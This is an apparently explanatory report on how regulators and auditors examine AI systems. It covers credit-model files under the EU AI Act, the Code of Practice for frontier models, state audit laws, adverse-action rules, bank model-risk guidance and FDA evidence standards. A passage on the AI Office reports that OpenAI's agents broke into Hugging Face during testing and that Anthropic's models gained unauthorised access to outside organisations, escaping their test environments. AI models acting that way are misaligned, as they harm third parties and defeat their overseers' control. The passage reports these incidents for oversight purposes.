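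The test data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. Representativeness is difficult for lenders because the bank sees repayment only for applicants it approved. Each month's retraining therefore uses data only from borrowers whom earlier versions approved. Article 10 requires providers to look for bias, especially where a system's outputs influence its later inputs, so the bank should address this feedback loop in its file. It might lend to a small random sample of applicants just below the cut-off and report how many repaid.

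Tests for ethnic bias raise a further difficulty because EU data protection law treats ethnicity, unlike sex or age, as a special category of personal data. Article 4a, which the Digital Omnibus added, allows a provider to process such data only if this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias and if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. The provider may not let other parties access the data, and must delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.

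These conditions protect applicants, but they make the test harder to audit. Read literally, they prevent an outside auditor from receiving the ethnicity data, and once the data is deleted, nobody can repeat the test on the same records. The bank could ask an auditor to watch the test and see only the totals. Otherwise, the signed report and the logs may be the best evidence left.

### Who checks the file

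Article 43 provides two main routes for conformity assessment. In the first, called internal control, the provider checks its own work, which ISO calls a first-party audit. The provider verifies that its quality management system meets Article 17, compares the technical file with the legal requirements, and confirms that its development process and monitoring plans match the file. It then signs the declaration of conformity and adds the CE marking, the sign that a product meets EU requirements.

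In the second route, a notified body examines the quality management system and the file, and issues a certificate if both are satisfactory. Annex VII gives it access to the training, validation and test data. It can require the provider to supply more evidence or run further tests, and it must run adequate tests itself if the provider's do not satisfy it. It can get white-box access, meaning access to the trained model and its parameters, only on a reasoned request and after other reasonable means have proved insufficient.

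Credit scoring uses internal control, as do hiring, education and nearly all the other uses in Annex III. The European Union confirmed in recitals in July 2026 that the only systems in that annex that currently involve notified bodies are biometric ones, such as those that identify people at a distance or infer emotions from biometric data. A provider of biometric systems may choose internal control only if it has fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications (technical rules that the Commission can adopt). Otherwise it needs a notified body.

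AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, is assessed under the procedure in the relevant product law, with the AI Act's requirements added. Some product laws let a manufacturer skip outside assessment if it applies harmonised standards. The manufacturer keeps this option only if it also applies harmonised standards or common specifications that cover all the AI requirements. Notified bodies that already assess such products may also assess the AI in them, under certain conditions, but they must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. A new Annex XIV sorts their competence partly by technology, with separate codes for systems that process structured data, generative systems and AI agents.

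The original Act's recitals explain why notified bodies have a narrow role. Professional certifiers had their experience in product safety, and lawmakers thought the risks of other AI systems were different enough to limit outside assessment at first. The Commission can later extend outside assessment to more of Annex III. The argument is reasonable, since a certificate from an assessor who doesn't understand credit models would give false assurance. But under internal control, the people who want to launch the model also decide whether its file is good enough.

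Under Article 21, a competent authority can make a reasoned request to the bank for everything needed to demonstrate the system's conformity, along with its logs. When their work requires it, bodies that enforce equality law can also obtain documentation through the market surveillance authority, the national body that polices AI systems on the market. A rejected applicant's complaint could therefore lead someone with no stake in the system's launch to examine its error figures for younger borrowers. If nobody requests the file, it may go unread outside the bank for the full ten-year retention period.

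### How a standard shifts the burden of proof

If a provider follows no harmonised standard, point 7 requires a detailed description of the solutions it adopted instead. The bank would have to explain why 5,000 test cases are enough, why it measures the error gap as it does, and why two points is an acceptable limit. A supervisor could question each of these choices.

A harmonised standard would shift the burden of proof towards the supervisor. If one specified 5,000 cases and a way to measure the gap, and the bank showed that it had followed the standard, the supervisor would presume that the bank met the corresponding requirement. A supervisor who thought the sample too small would have to show that the model failed the legal requirement despite following the standard. Companies can ignore a standard, but they then lose the presumption.

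In its request for the standards, the European Commission said that the presumption applies only to the requirements of Articles 9 to 15 that a standard, or part of one, covers, and only once the standard's reference has appeared in the Official Journal. Following a standard on data quality would give the bank no presumption that it meets the cybersecurity requirements.

European standards bodies approved EN 18286, the quality-management standard, in June 2026, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act*. The Commission cited it in October through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274, according to Digital Policy Alert. The standard covers how providers in every sector set up, run and maintain a quality management system, according to CEN-CENELEC.

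Article 17 requires the provider to have a quality management system, which consists of written policies and procedures. These must cover design control, testing, data management, record-keeping and the reporting of serious incidents, among other matters. The provider must also state who is responsible for what.

The legal effect of EN 18286 is slightly less clear than the citation suggests. The Commission's description of the presumption stops at Article 15, but quality management is in Article 17. The law firm Arthur Cox still takes the presumption to cover Article 17. Amended Article 40 gives this view some support, because it now mentions a presumption for the part of the Act that contains Article 17. However, it does so only in a passage about joint standards for regulated products.

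Under Article 17(4), a financial institution such as a bank meets most of the AI Act's quality-management duty by complying with the internal governance rules of EU financial services law. It must still meet the Act's own requirements on risk management, monitoring after launch and incident reporting, and take any harmonised standards into account.

The missing standards would help the bank more. They concern risk management, the quality of data sets, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The Commission also requested one on conformity assessment. Cybersecurity has a partial substitute, because a system that meets the conditions of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a law on the security of digital products, also counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirement. No similar rule covers the bank's error rates or the reasons shown on its loan officers'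 screen. The standards on transparency and human oversight could eventually recommend particular ways to explain a score, but a provider could still choose another method and justify it under point 7.

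## What must developers of the most capable models show, and to whom?

A credit model has one use, which its file can cover in detail, but the developer of a large language model cannot list every use in advance because customers apply the same model to essays, software and chemistry homework. For the most capable models, lawmakers worry mainly about rare, large disasters, such as a cyberattack on a power grid or a weapon made using a model. The EU requires developers to report on these risks to its AI Office. Illinois will require a yearly outside audit from 2028. California regulates the auditors but does not require developers to hire one.

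### Compliance, controls and safety

An auditor of such a developer might judge whether the company followed its own safety rules, whether its controls work, or whether the model is safe, and the answers to these three questions can differ.

Suppose a developer has built a model that is good at finding security holes in software. The developer's published safety framework requires staff to run the model on 100 hacking tasks before release. If it completes 50 or more, only vetted security firms may use it. The model completes 31, so the developer releases it to the public, with a filter meant to block requests for help with attacks.

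The auditor judges compliance with the framework by checking that staff ran all 100 tasks before release, counted the successes correctly and applied the cut-off. Test logs, dated approvals and interviews would mostly be enough to confirm this. To judge the filter, the auditor has to test it, perhaps by sending 1,000 disguised requests for attack code and counting how many get through.

Judging whether the model is safe is much harder. The 100 tasks may not resemble real attacks. Staff may have made little effort to bring out the model's best performance, and a determined hacker who gives the model better tools might raise the score from 31 to 60. The cut-off of 50 may also be too high. The developer could follow every rule in its framework, with a filter that works as designed, and still release a dangerous model, or it could skip a required test on a model that turns out to be harmless.

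### Documentation for general-purpose models

Article 53 of the AI Act requires almost every provider of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation, and Annex XI lists the minimum contents. Section 1 of the annex covers the model's intended tasks, architecture, training data and number of parameters, as well as the computing power and energy used in training. The provider must also explain its main design choices and, where applicable, "the relevance of the different parameters". The same phrase appears in the rules for high-risk systems, but it is even harder to apply to a model with hundreds of billions of weights.

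Section 2 applies only to models with systemic risk, which are the most capable ones and could cause harm across the EU if they failed. The Act presumes a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Providers of these models must also document their evaluations, their adversarial testing and how the software components fit together.

Providers can use the voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply. According to the European Commission, the code's transparency and copyright chapters are for all providers of general-purpose models, and its Safety and Security chapter is only for those whose models carry systemic risk. The transparency chapter covers Section 1 of the annex and the safety chapter covers Section 2, according to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter*.

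The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio et al., 2025) requires companies that sign it to keep detailed descriptions of their models' architecture, evaluations and safeguards for at least ten years. They must also record their key risk decisions and their reasons for choosing particular methods. The AI Office receives these records only if it asks for them.

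### The Model Report

Signatories must give the AI Office access to the Safety and Security Model Report, without being asked, by the time they put the model on the market. They may redact only what national security law requires. If the Office considers a signatory to be acting in good faith, the signatory may send the full report up to 15 business days later, as long as it provides an interim version.

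The report must give detailed reasons why the model's risks are acceptable. Signatories normally define risk tiers, which are measurable levels of capability such as 50 of the 100 hacking tasks. They must also leave a safety margin for error, including the possibility that testers failed to bring out everything the model can do. The developer in the example would have to explain why 31 is far enough below 50. It would also have to state the foreseeable conditions that would invalidate its reasoning, such as better hacking tools that the model could use.

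The supporting evidence includes:

- all evaluation results relevant to understanding the risks, with an account of how staff ran and scored each test and how they tried to bring out the model's full ability
- at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation
- a comparison of the risks with the safeguards in place and with the model's abilities fully brought out
- a description of the safeguards and their limitations
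- the access and other resources that internal and external evaluators had
- any available reports from external evaluators, or a justification if none took part

Random samples prevent a developer from showing only flattering transcripts, but five are too few to reliably reveal an uncommon fault. If a scoring error affects one transcript in ten, five random transcripts have about a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of containing no example of it. With 50 transcripts, the chance falls to about 0.5%. The AI Office can ask for a larger sample, and would often need one to check a developer's scoring.

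The Code covers all three kinds of judgement, but the developer makes each of them first. It must review its framework at least once a year, including whether it followed the framework and whether it is still adequate. It must describe how its safeguards meet the requirement to withstand attempts to defeat them. It also decides whether the risks are acceptable, and must not release the model if it decides they are not.

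Outsiders can check some of this work. After release, signatories must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market and to the version with the fewest safeguards. They may skip this if the model counts as no riskier than one already assessed. Signatories may not retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules, and normally may not delay publication of the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days. In the example, evaluators could test whether better tools raise the score from 31 to 60 and publish the result.

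It is less clear who qualifies as an evaluator. In June 2026 the European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) invited experts to a workshop on how independent and how qualified external evaluators should be.

Developers must update the report when something materially undermines their justification, and at least every six months for their most capable models, with a few exceptions. Each update includes a version number and a log of changes. The public may see much less, because signatories must publish a summary only if it is needed to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they can leave out sensitive commercial information.

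### Interpretability in the Code

The Code's ten commitments do not mention interpretability. They require evaluations that are "at least state-of-the-art" and use methods appropriate to the model and the risk. The examples include question sets, benchmarks, red-teaming and studies of how much a model helps people with a dangerous task. These all test what a model does. The list also includes "model organisms", which are models that researchers deliberately train to have a fault so that they can study it. They could do so by examining the model's internals or by testing what it does.

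Since these are only examples, a developer may include an analysis of the model's internals in its report. If such an analysis became the state of the art for some risk, the developer might have to include one. At present, a developer that relies only on behavioural tests can cite the many methods the Code names.

Samwald and colleagues list several forms of access for evaluators who test a model after release: an API (a connection through which software sends inputs and receives outputs), work on the developer's premises, hardware that the developer supplies, or publicly downloadable parameters. Downloadable parameters give white-box access, but the other forms may give only black-box access, depending on what the developer allows. This part of the Code does not entitle evaluators to see activations. The Model Report must at least state what access evaluators had, so the AI Office can tell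 whether any of them looked inside the model.

The Code gives more attention to chains of thought, the step-by-step reasoning that some models write before they answer. Developers must give these to external evaluators where they exist. A developer might also have to tell the AI Office if a new model's chain of thought has become harder for people to read. But a chain of thought may not match the computation that produced the answer, and the Code lists "unfaithful chain-of-thought traces" as an example of undesirable behaviour.

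The Code requires something closer to an explanation after a serious incident. A signatory must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that its model was involved, and must later provide a root cause analysis. The analysis must describe the outputs that led to the incident and the factors that contributed to those outputs, including the inputs and any failure of the safeguards. The signatory could add findings about the model's internals if it had any.

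### The AI Office's powers and its first requests

Article 91 of the AI Act lets the Commission, acting through the AI Office, request a provider's documentation and "any additional information that is necessary" to assess compliance (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 91 Power to Request Documentation and Information*). Companies can ignore a simple request about an AI system but must answer one about a general-purpose model. The maximum fine for ignoring such a request, or for giving inaccurate, incomplete or misleading answers, is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover (Mondaq, *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*), whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini, 2026). A company with a turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of up to €600 million.

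If the answers are insufficient, the Office can evaluate the model itself under Article 92. It can ask for access through an API or by other technical means, including source code. The article does not mention weights or activations, but its reference to other technical means is probably broad enough to include them. The Office can also require corrective measures and, in serious cases, restrict the model's availability in the EU.

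The Office sent its first requests in late August 2026. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported them on 26 August, although Mondaq dates them to 29 August. According to Mondaq, one set went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a detailed summary of their training data nor joined informal talks with the Office. A second set concerned security, external evaluations and monitoring models after release. The Commission did not name the recipients, but they included developers of some of the most advanced models. *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (Nemko Digital, 2026) adds that the questions covered protection against model theft, external evaluators' access and what developers did with the evaluators' advice.

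AFP's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) explained that these requests are a preliminary step before a possible formal investigation. By October, the Office was also asking about two incidents companies had disclosed in July. During security testing, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where programmers share models. Anthropic's models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The Office decided that the documents the companies had volunteered were insufficient, according to a Euronews report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

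Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act applies to these incidents. The Act has exemptions for research, and some experts argue that it covers only models already on the market. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* agreed that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but said that the Act does apply once a model escapes its test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face.

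Both companies have signed the Code, which commits them to assessing risks during development as well as after release. This weakens any claim that testing was outside the Office's remit, but it does not settle the legal question, because a voluntary code cannot extend the law's scope.

On 4 December 2026, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. The sources said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

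The Office may not have enough staff to use its powers fully. Before those powers took effect, 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Pisonero Hernández of the news agency Agence Europe. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommended having at least 160 people by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models alone. A small team can read reports and ask questions, but evaluating many models itself would take far more work.

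### The annual audit in Illinois

Illinois goes further than California and New York by requiring developers to hire an independent auditor every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) became law in July 2026 after passing the House 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*). The audit requirement applies to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold.

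From 2028, each of these companies must publish a frontier AI framework and comply with it. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten topics, including the thresholds it uses to identify catastrophic risk, its safeguards and the security of its model weights. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime committed without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades control.

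The auditor examines compliance with Section 10 of the Act, which sets out duties for the framework and for the public report that accompanies each new model, and bans misleading statements. The duty to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours is in Section 15, outside the audit's stated scope. The auditor would still look at incidents indirectly, because the framework must describe how the company identifies and responds to them.

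In the hacking example, the auditor would check that the developer ran the 100 tasks and applied its own cut-off. The Act sets neither, so a developer that wants a clean audit has a reason to write a vague framework with high thresholds. Publishing the framework limits this somewhat because outsiders can criticise a weak one, and a developer that materially changes its framework must publish a justification within 30 days.

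The ban on misleading statements could bring the auditor closer to judging safety, but only if the developer has made claims about catastrophic risk from its models. Such claims may not be materially false or misleading, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. If the developer in the example had announced that its model could not help with a serious cyberattack, an auditor checking compliance with all of Section 10 would have to consider whether the developer had good grounds for the claim.

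The auditor must also assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether it has made senior people responsible and given them enough authority. Accountants use "internal controls" for procedures such as approvals and the separation of duties. The Act does not make clear whether the term also covers technical safeguards. If it does not, an auditor would confirm that a senior manager had approved the filter on the hacking model but would not have to test the filter.

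The access rule is similarly unclear about whether the auditor can examine the model. It entitles the auditor to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything the company publishes under the Act, but it does not list the model itself. An auditor who wanted to run the model or examine its weights would have to argue that the audit could not be done properly otherwise. That would be difficult if the audit only had to establish whether staff had followed a written procedure.

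The developer may also impose security rules, such as requiring the auditor to read documents on the developer's premises and banning notes and copies. The developer has good reasons to protect its secrets, but without notes an auditor would struggle to compile the file that ISAE 3000 requires.

To protect the auditor's independence, neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay must not depend on the result. The auditor must have experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. But the developer chooses its auditor, so an auditor who hopes for next year's contract has some reason to be lenient.

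The audit report must describe:

- whether the company has substantially complied with Section 10
- any material deviations, the reasons for them and recommendations for improvement
- the company's internal controls
- the people involved, any conflicts of interest and how the auditor managed them
- the auditor's methods and the kinds of information reviewed

The lead auditor must sign the report. Within 30 days of receiving it, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and Attorney General. The company may redact trade secrets and details that could endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must keep the full report for as long as it deploys a frontier model, plus five years.

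Officials can ask the company for access to the report, but the Act allows redactions in that version too. A separate provision exempts from public disclosure any unredacted report that officials hold, so lawmakers evidently expected them to obtain some. The Act does not explain how officials would get one if a company refused.

Only the Attorney General can sue for penalties, which reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A company can incur them if it fails to commission an audit, misses an incident report or breaks its own framework. The maximum for a first violation is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company with revenue of $500 million, and a smaller percentage for larger companies. A published finding that a company broke its own safety rules might well cost it more than the fine.

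### The objection that auditors lack a standard

TechNet, a trade association for technology companies, objected that auditors would have to make subjective judgements because no national standards exist for this work. The Act's text partly supports this objection. Auditors must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", which the Act does not identify. They must also decide whether a company has "substantially" complied and which deviations are "material".

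The law's sponsors have defended it in more general terms. Representative Daniel Didech told Capitol News Illinois that governments had responded to cars, electricity and air travel "by building safeguards", rather than by banning them or leaving them alone. In a statement from the Illinois Senate Democrats, Senator Mary Edly-Allen argued for safeguards "before a preventable catastrophe occurs". Both give reasons to regulate before a disaster, but in these remarks neither explains how two auditors who examine the same company would reach the same conclusion.

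The need for judgement is not a strong objection on its own. Financial auditors decide what is material in every engagement, but they have decades of shared rules and precedent, which auditors of frontier developers lack. How much this lack matters depends on how specific the developer's framework is. Two auditors would probably agree on whether staff ran 100 tasks before release, but could easily disagree on whether the company applied "appropriate mitigations". Developers write their own frameworks, so they can remove much of the subjectivity by making specific commitments.

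### California, New York and the White House accord

California's AB 1405 bars auditors from evaluating their own earlier work, so a firm that designed a developer's safety tests could not then audit those tests. The Illinois Act has no such rule, although its ban on financial interests might exclude some of the same firms.

The two states also have different record-keeping rules. California's ten-year retention rule covers the auditor's supporting documents as well as the report. Illinois requires the developer to keep the report, but the Act does not specify how long the auditor must keep the supporting documents. An official who doubted a conclusion several years later would probably find it easier to retrace the auditor's work in California.

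The Independent Verification Organizations under SB 813 may come closer to auditing safety itself, because they must have expertise in AI risks. How deeply they will examine a model depends partly on criteria the state has not yet published.

| | Did the company follow its own rules? | Do its controls work? | Is the model safe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU (AI Act and Code) | The developer reviews this at least yearly | The developer describes its safeguards and their limits; external evaluators can test them | The developer justifies the risks; the AI Office can evaluate the model |
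| Illinois | An outside auditor reports every year | The auditor assesses internal controls, perhaps without testing technical safeguards | The audit covers this only through the ban on misleading statements |
| California | A registered auditor may check, if the company hires one | A registered auditor may check, if the company hires one | Voluntary verification organisations may assess risks |

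New York's RAISE Act also imposes transparency, safety and reporting duties on large developers, according to Levi and colleagues. Accounts differ on whether it requires an audit. Capitol News Illinois reported that New York requires a single independent audit when a developer first becomes large enough to fall under the law. The law firm Latham & Watkins wrote that the Illinois audit duty has no equivalent in New York or California. On either account, New York does not require annual audits.

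At the federal level, President Trump and six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed an accord on 29 September 2026. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. This is closer to an audit of how a company manages risk than to a test of its models. The accord is voluntary, so a company that signed it would not violate federal law by failing to hire the auditor.

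## What evidence do regulators of credit, medicine and hiring already accept?

Supervisors have not yet inspected a credit model's file under the AI Act, and the first annual audits in Illinois have not yet taken place. Regulators of lending, medicine and hiring have judged statistical tools for much longer, so they have a record of what they accepted and rejected. Several of their rules changed in 2025 and 2026.

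### Reasons for refusing credit

US lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require a lender that rejects an application to give the applicant a written statement of reasons, called an adverse action notice. The statement "must be specific" and give the principal reasons, according to WBK's *CFPB Issues Circular Explaining the Adverse Action Notification Requirements*.

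Regulation B asks for less than an account of how the model works. Under its official commentary, a lender can name a factor such as "length of residence" without explaining how or why it counted against the applicant. The lender must choose from the factors it actually scored, but the commentary doesn't prescribe one way of choosing. It offers two as examples: compare the applicant with people who only just passed, or with all applicants. Suppose a rejected applicant has these points:

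| Factor | Her points | Average of applicants just above the cut-off | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 120 | 150 | 190 |
| Existing debts | 100 | 140 | 150 |

Compared with people who only just passed, the applicant loses 40 points on existing debts and 30 on payment history. Compared with all applicants, she loses 50 on existing debts and 70 on payment history. A notice usually lists several reasons, so both would probably appear. But a lender that uses dozens of factors could write two honest notices about the same refusal that list different reasons, depending on the comparison group.

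Both methods suit a scorecard, where each factor adds its own points. In a neural network, the effect of one factor depends on the others, so the lender has to estimate that effect with an attribution method.

In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) concluded that lenders owe applicants specific reasons for their decisions even when their algorithms are too complex for them to identify those reasons accurately. The bureau would not accept a generic statement that an applicant fell short of the lender's own standard, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig. According to Cooley's *CFPB Warns Complex Consumer Credit Decision Models May Violate ECOA* (2022), merely using a model may break the law if the lender cannot state its reasons. In a footnote, the bureau added that after-the-fact explanation methods only approximate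 a model and that lenders must be able to validate the approximation, in effect asking for evidence that the explanation is faithful to the model.

The CFPB withdrew that circular on 12 May 2025, along with 66 other guidance documents. Its new leadership held that even lawful guidance should be reinstated only if needed to reduce compliance burdens, according to Krieg DeVault. The bureau has also dropped most of its enforcement actions, according to Morgan Lewis' *CFPB Guidance Tracker Rescinded & Remaining*.

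The duty to give specific reasons still applies, because it comes from the Act and Regulation B. A lender can now argue, without contradicting the bureau's published guidance, that complexity excuses a vaguer notice, but the regulation's wording gives that argument little support. Losing the footnote on validating explanations matters more, because Regulation B contains nothing so explicit.

### What counts as an explanation in EU law

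The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's top court, considered a similar question in a case about a phone contract worth €10 a month. An Austrian operator refused the contract after Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit-assessment company, gave the customer a poor automated rating. According to the CJEU, an Austrian court had already found that Dun & Bradstreet broke the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) by failing to give her "meaningful information about the logic involved". The court responsible for enforcing that decision asked what the company had to do in practice.

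In *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (2025), case C-203/22, the EU's Court of Justice held that Dun & Bradstreet Austria must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to CK's data. The company does not have to disclose the algorithm, according to Data Protection Hub's summary, *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. The court thought that a complex formula, or a detailed description of every step, would fail as an explanation because it would be neither concise nor intelligible. It suggested that telling CK how far different personal data would have changed the result could be enough.

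The bank in the running example could produce such an answer by running its credit model twice. The applicant scored 540 against a cut-off of 600. If the bank removes her two missed payments from the input and the score rises to 610, it can tell her that the missed payments made the difference. An auditor could repeat the test exactly with her application and only black-box access to the same version of the model.

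The answer could still mislead her. Someone with no missed payments would probably also have smaller debts, so the invented applicant may not resemble anyone the bank has ever lent to.

If a company claims that an explanation would expose a trade secret, it must give the information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the applicant's rights against the company's. An authority could therefore see more than the applicant does. A diagram of a network's circuits would probably fail as an explanation to the applicant, but it might help a court-appointed expert check what the applicant was told.

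The duty can also reach a company that never deals with the customer directly. In an earlier case about the German credit bureau SCHUFA, the court treated a credit score as an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it, as Arthur Cox explains. This GDPR right is separate from the one in Article 86 of the AI Act.

### How US bank supervisors check a model

An adverse action notice concerns one applicant, but bank supervisors also want to know whether the model works across the whole portfolio, because a model that underestimates defaults can ruin a bank. For fifteen years, their main reference was *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), known as SR 11-7, which the Federal Reserve issued jointly with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the supervisor of national banks.

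SR 11-7 divided validation into three parts. First, the bank had to evaluate the model's conceptual soundness by reviewing its design and the evidence for its methods and variables. Second, it had to monitor the model in use and check whether changes in customers or markets called for an adjustment. Third, it had to compare the model's outputs with real outcomes. Suppose the credit model predicted 500 defaults among 10,000 loans and 640 borrowers defaulted. Defaults were 28% above the forecast, so if the bank had set a tolerance of 20% beforehand, it would have to adjust, recalibrate or rebuild the model.

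Under SR 11-7, models were generally supposed to be validated by people who did not build or use them. The guidance also called for documentation detailed enough for outsiders to understand "how the model operates", but it did not specify what would be enough for a neural network.

On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced SR 11-7 with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2. The agencies kept the three parts of validation but loosened much of the rest.

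| | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Review | Every model at least once a year | Frequency depends on the model and its use |
| Independence | Validators generally have no part in building or using the model | Rigour matters more than where validators sit in the organisation, but those who challenge a model still need enough independence to be objective |
| Conceptual soundness | Review of the design and the evidence for it | The same, but "interpretability measures" or comparison with other models may be more practical than evaluating theory |
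| Documentation | Enough for an outsider to understand how the model operates | "Adequate" documentation, for example to keep operations running and track recommendations |
| Main audience | All banking organisations the agencies supervise, in proportion to their size and use of models | Mainly those with more than $30 billion in assets |

SR 26-2 is also explicitly unenforceable. Supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, but they can still act if poor model management leads to legal violations or unsafe practices.

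The reference to interpretability measures was not in the 2011 letter. It leaves the choice to the bank and names no technique, so a bank could use either attribution scores or an analysis of the network's internals. But a validator who has done a mechanistic analysis now has an obvious place to report it.

SR 26-2 excludes generative AI, as the press and law firms have correctly reported. In a footnote, the agencies call generative and agentic models "novel and rapidly evolving" and exclude them, but keep other AI models in scope. The OCC's accompanying bulletin, *Model Risk Management* (2026), contains the same exclusion and rescinds the OCC's 1997 examination guidance on credit-scoring models. SR 26-2 therefore covers an American bank's neural network for predicting defaults, but not a language model that reads applications and recommends a decision. The bank must decide for itself how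 to control the language model, which is probably harder to validate than the neural network.

The agencies promised to ask the public for information about banks' use of AI but had not done so by 12 June. That day, CNA's *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* reported, citing unnamed sources, that examiners were already asking banks to map their use of AI in lending and other higher-risk areas.

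On 4 November the OCC partly filled the gap with *Super Intelligence* (2026), a bulletin announcing a framework for its examiners. "Super intelligence" is the federal government's new name for AI, and the framework covers everyday uses such as credit decisions and fraud detection. It includes sections on testing, documentation and auditability. Examiners can place each use in one of four risk tiers, partly according to whether someone can trace an output to a rationale good enough for an adverse action notice. Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026) gives real-time credit decisions as an example of the top tier.

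The OCC also recognised that validating a system once may not be enough if its outputs vary from run to run or a vendor changes the underlying model, according to Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026). Examiners may look for records that let someone reconstruct an AI system's important actions, according to National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework*. A log showing that an agent read an application, checked a credit file and sent a refusal could satisfy this without explaining the computation behind each step.

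The framework creates no new requirements, and the OCC doesn't expect banks to assess themselves against it. It covers only the banks the OCC supervises. State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, and their umbrella group published its own questions, document requests and risk tiers in September, according to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026).

### Medicine and the test of outcomes

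Medical regulators have the most experience of approving things that nobody fully understands. To approve a drug, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires substantial evidence from well-controlled studies that it works, but does not require the company to know why. If nobody knows how the drug acts in the body, FDA rules require the company to disclose this on the label.

Regulators have good reason to put outcomes first, because a correct explanation of what a drug does in the body can still lead to a wrong conclusion about whether it helps patients. In the 1980s, doctors knew that irregular heartbeats after a heart attack predicted death, and that the drugs encainide and flecainide suppressed them. This suggested that the drugs would save lives. In the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, researchers gave the drugs or a placebo to patients whose irregular heartbeats the drugs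 had already been shown to suppress. Of the 755 patients on the drugs, 63 died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo.

The FDA took a similar approach to IDx-DR, which it authorised in 2018 to detect diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina without a specialist reading them. The developer enrolled 900 people with diabetes at primary care sites and compared the system's results with those of expert graders. The developer had committed in advance to detecting at least 85% of people with more than mild disease and clearing at least 82.5% of those without it. The system detected about 87% and cleared about 90%. Because the trial involved the camera, the clinic staff and the patients as well as the software, it could have revealed faults that examining the network alone would miss.

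A trial also has limits. If the network relied on a quirk of the trial's camera, its results would look excellent in the trial but could get worse at a clinic with a different camera. Analyzing the network's internals might reveal this reliance in advance, but someone would still have to test the system with the new camera to learn how many patients it misses.

Drug companies also use AI to produce evidence for the FDA. In January 2025 the agency published draft guidance on judging the credibility of these AI models, meaning how far their output can be trusted for a particular purpose. The company first states the question and the model's exact role in answering it. It then rates the risk by how much the model influences the decision and how serious a wrong decision would be.

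In one of the FDA's examples, a drug can cause a life-threatening reaction, and a company wants a model to decide which trial participants can go home after a dose instead of being monitored in hospital for a day. The risk is high because the model alone makes the decision and a mistake could kill a participant. The company would plan tests to suit that risk, carry them out, report any departures from the plan and judge whether the model is good enough for this use. If it is not, the company can gather more evidence, add controls or give the model less influence, for example by having a doctor review a second test before anyone goes home.

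The FDA acknowledged in the draft that it can be hard to work out how a complex model reaches its conclusions. It proposed that companies disclose how they built and tested the model, including its inputs, architecture and training data. A company could disclose all of this without knowing what the model had learned.

Since December 2022, US law has also let the FDA approve planned changes to a medical device in advance. Under the agency's guidance, finalised in December 2024, the developer of an AI device describes each planned change, the tests a new version must pass, and the benefits and risks. If IDx-DR's developer had an approved plan for adding a second camera, it could run the agreed tests and release the update without a new submission, though a change outside the plan could still need one. The bank's retraining plan under Annex IV of the AI Act has much the same purpose, but nobody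 outside the bank has to approve it.

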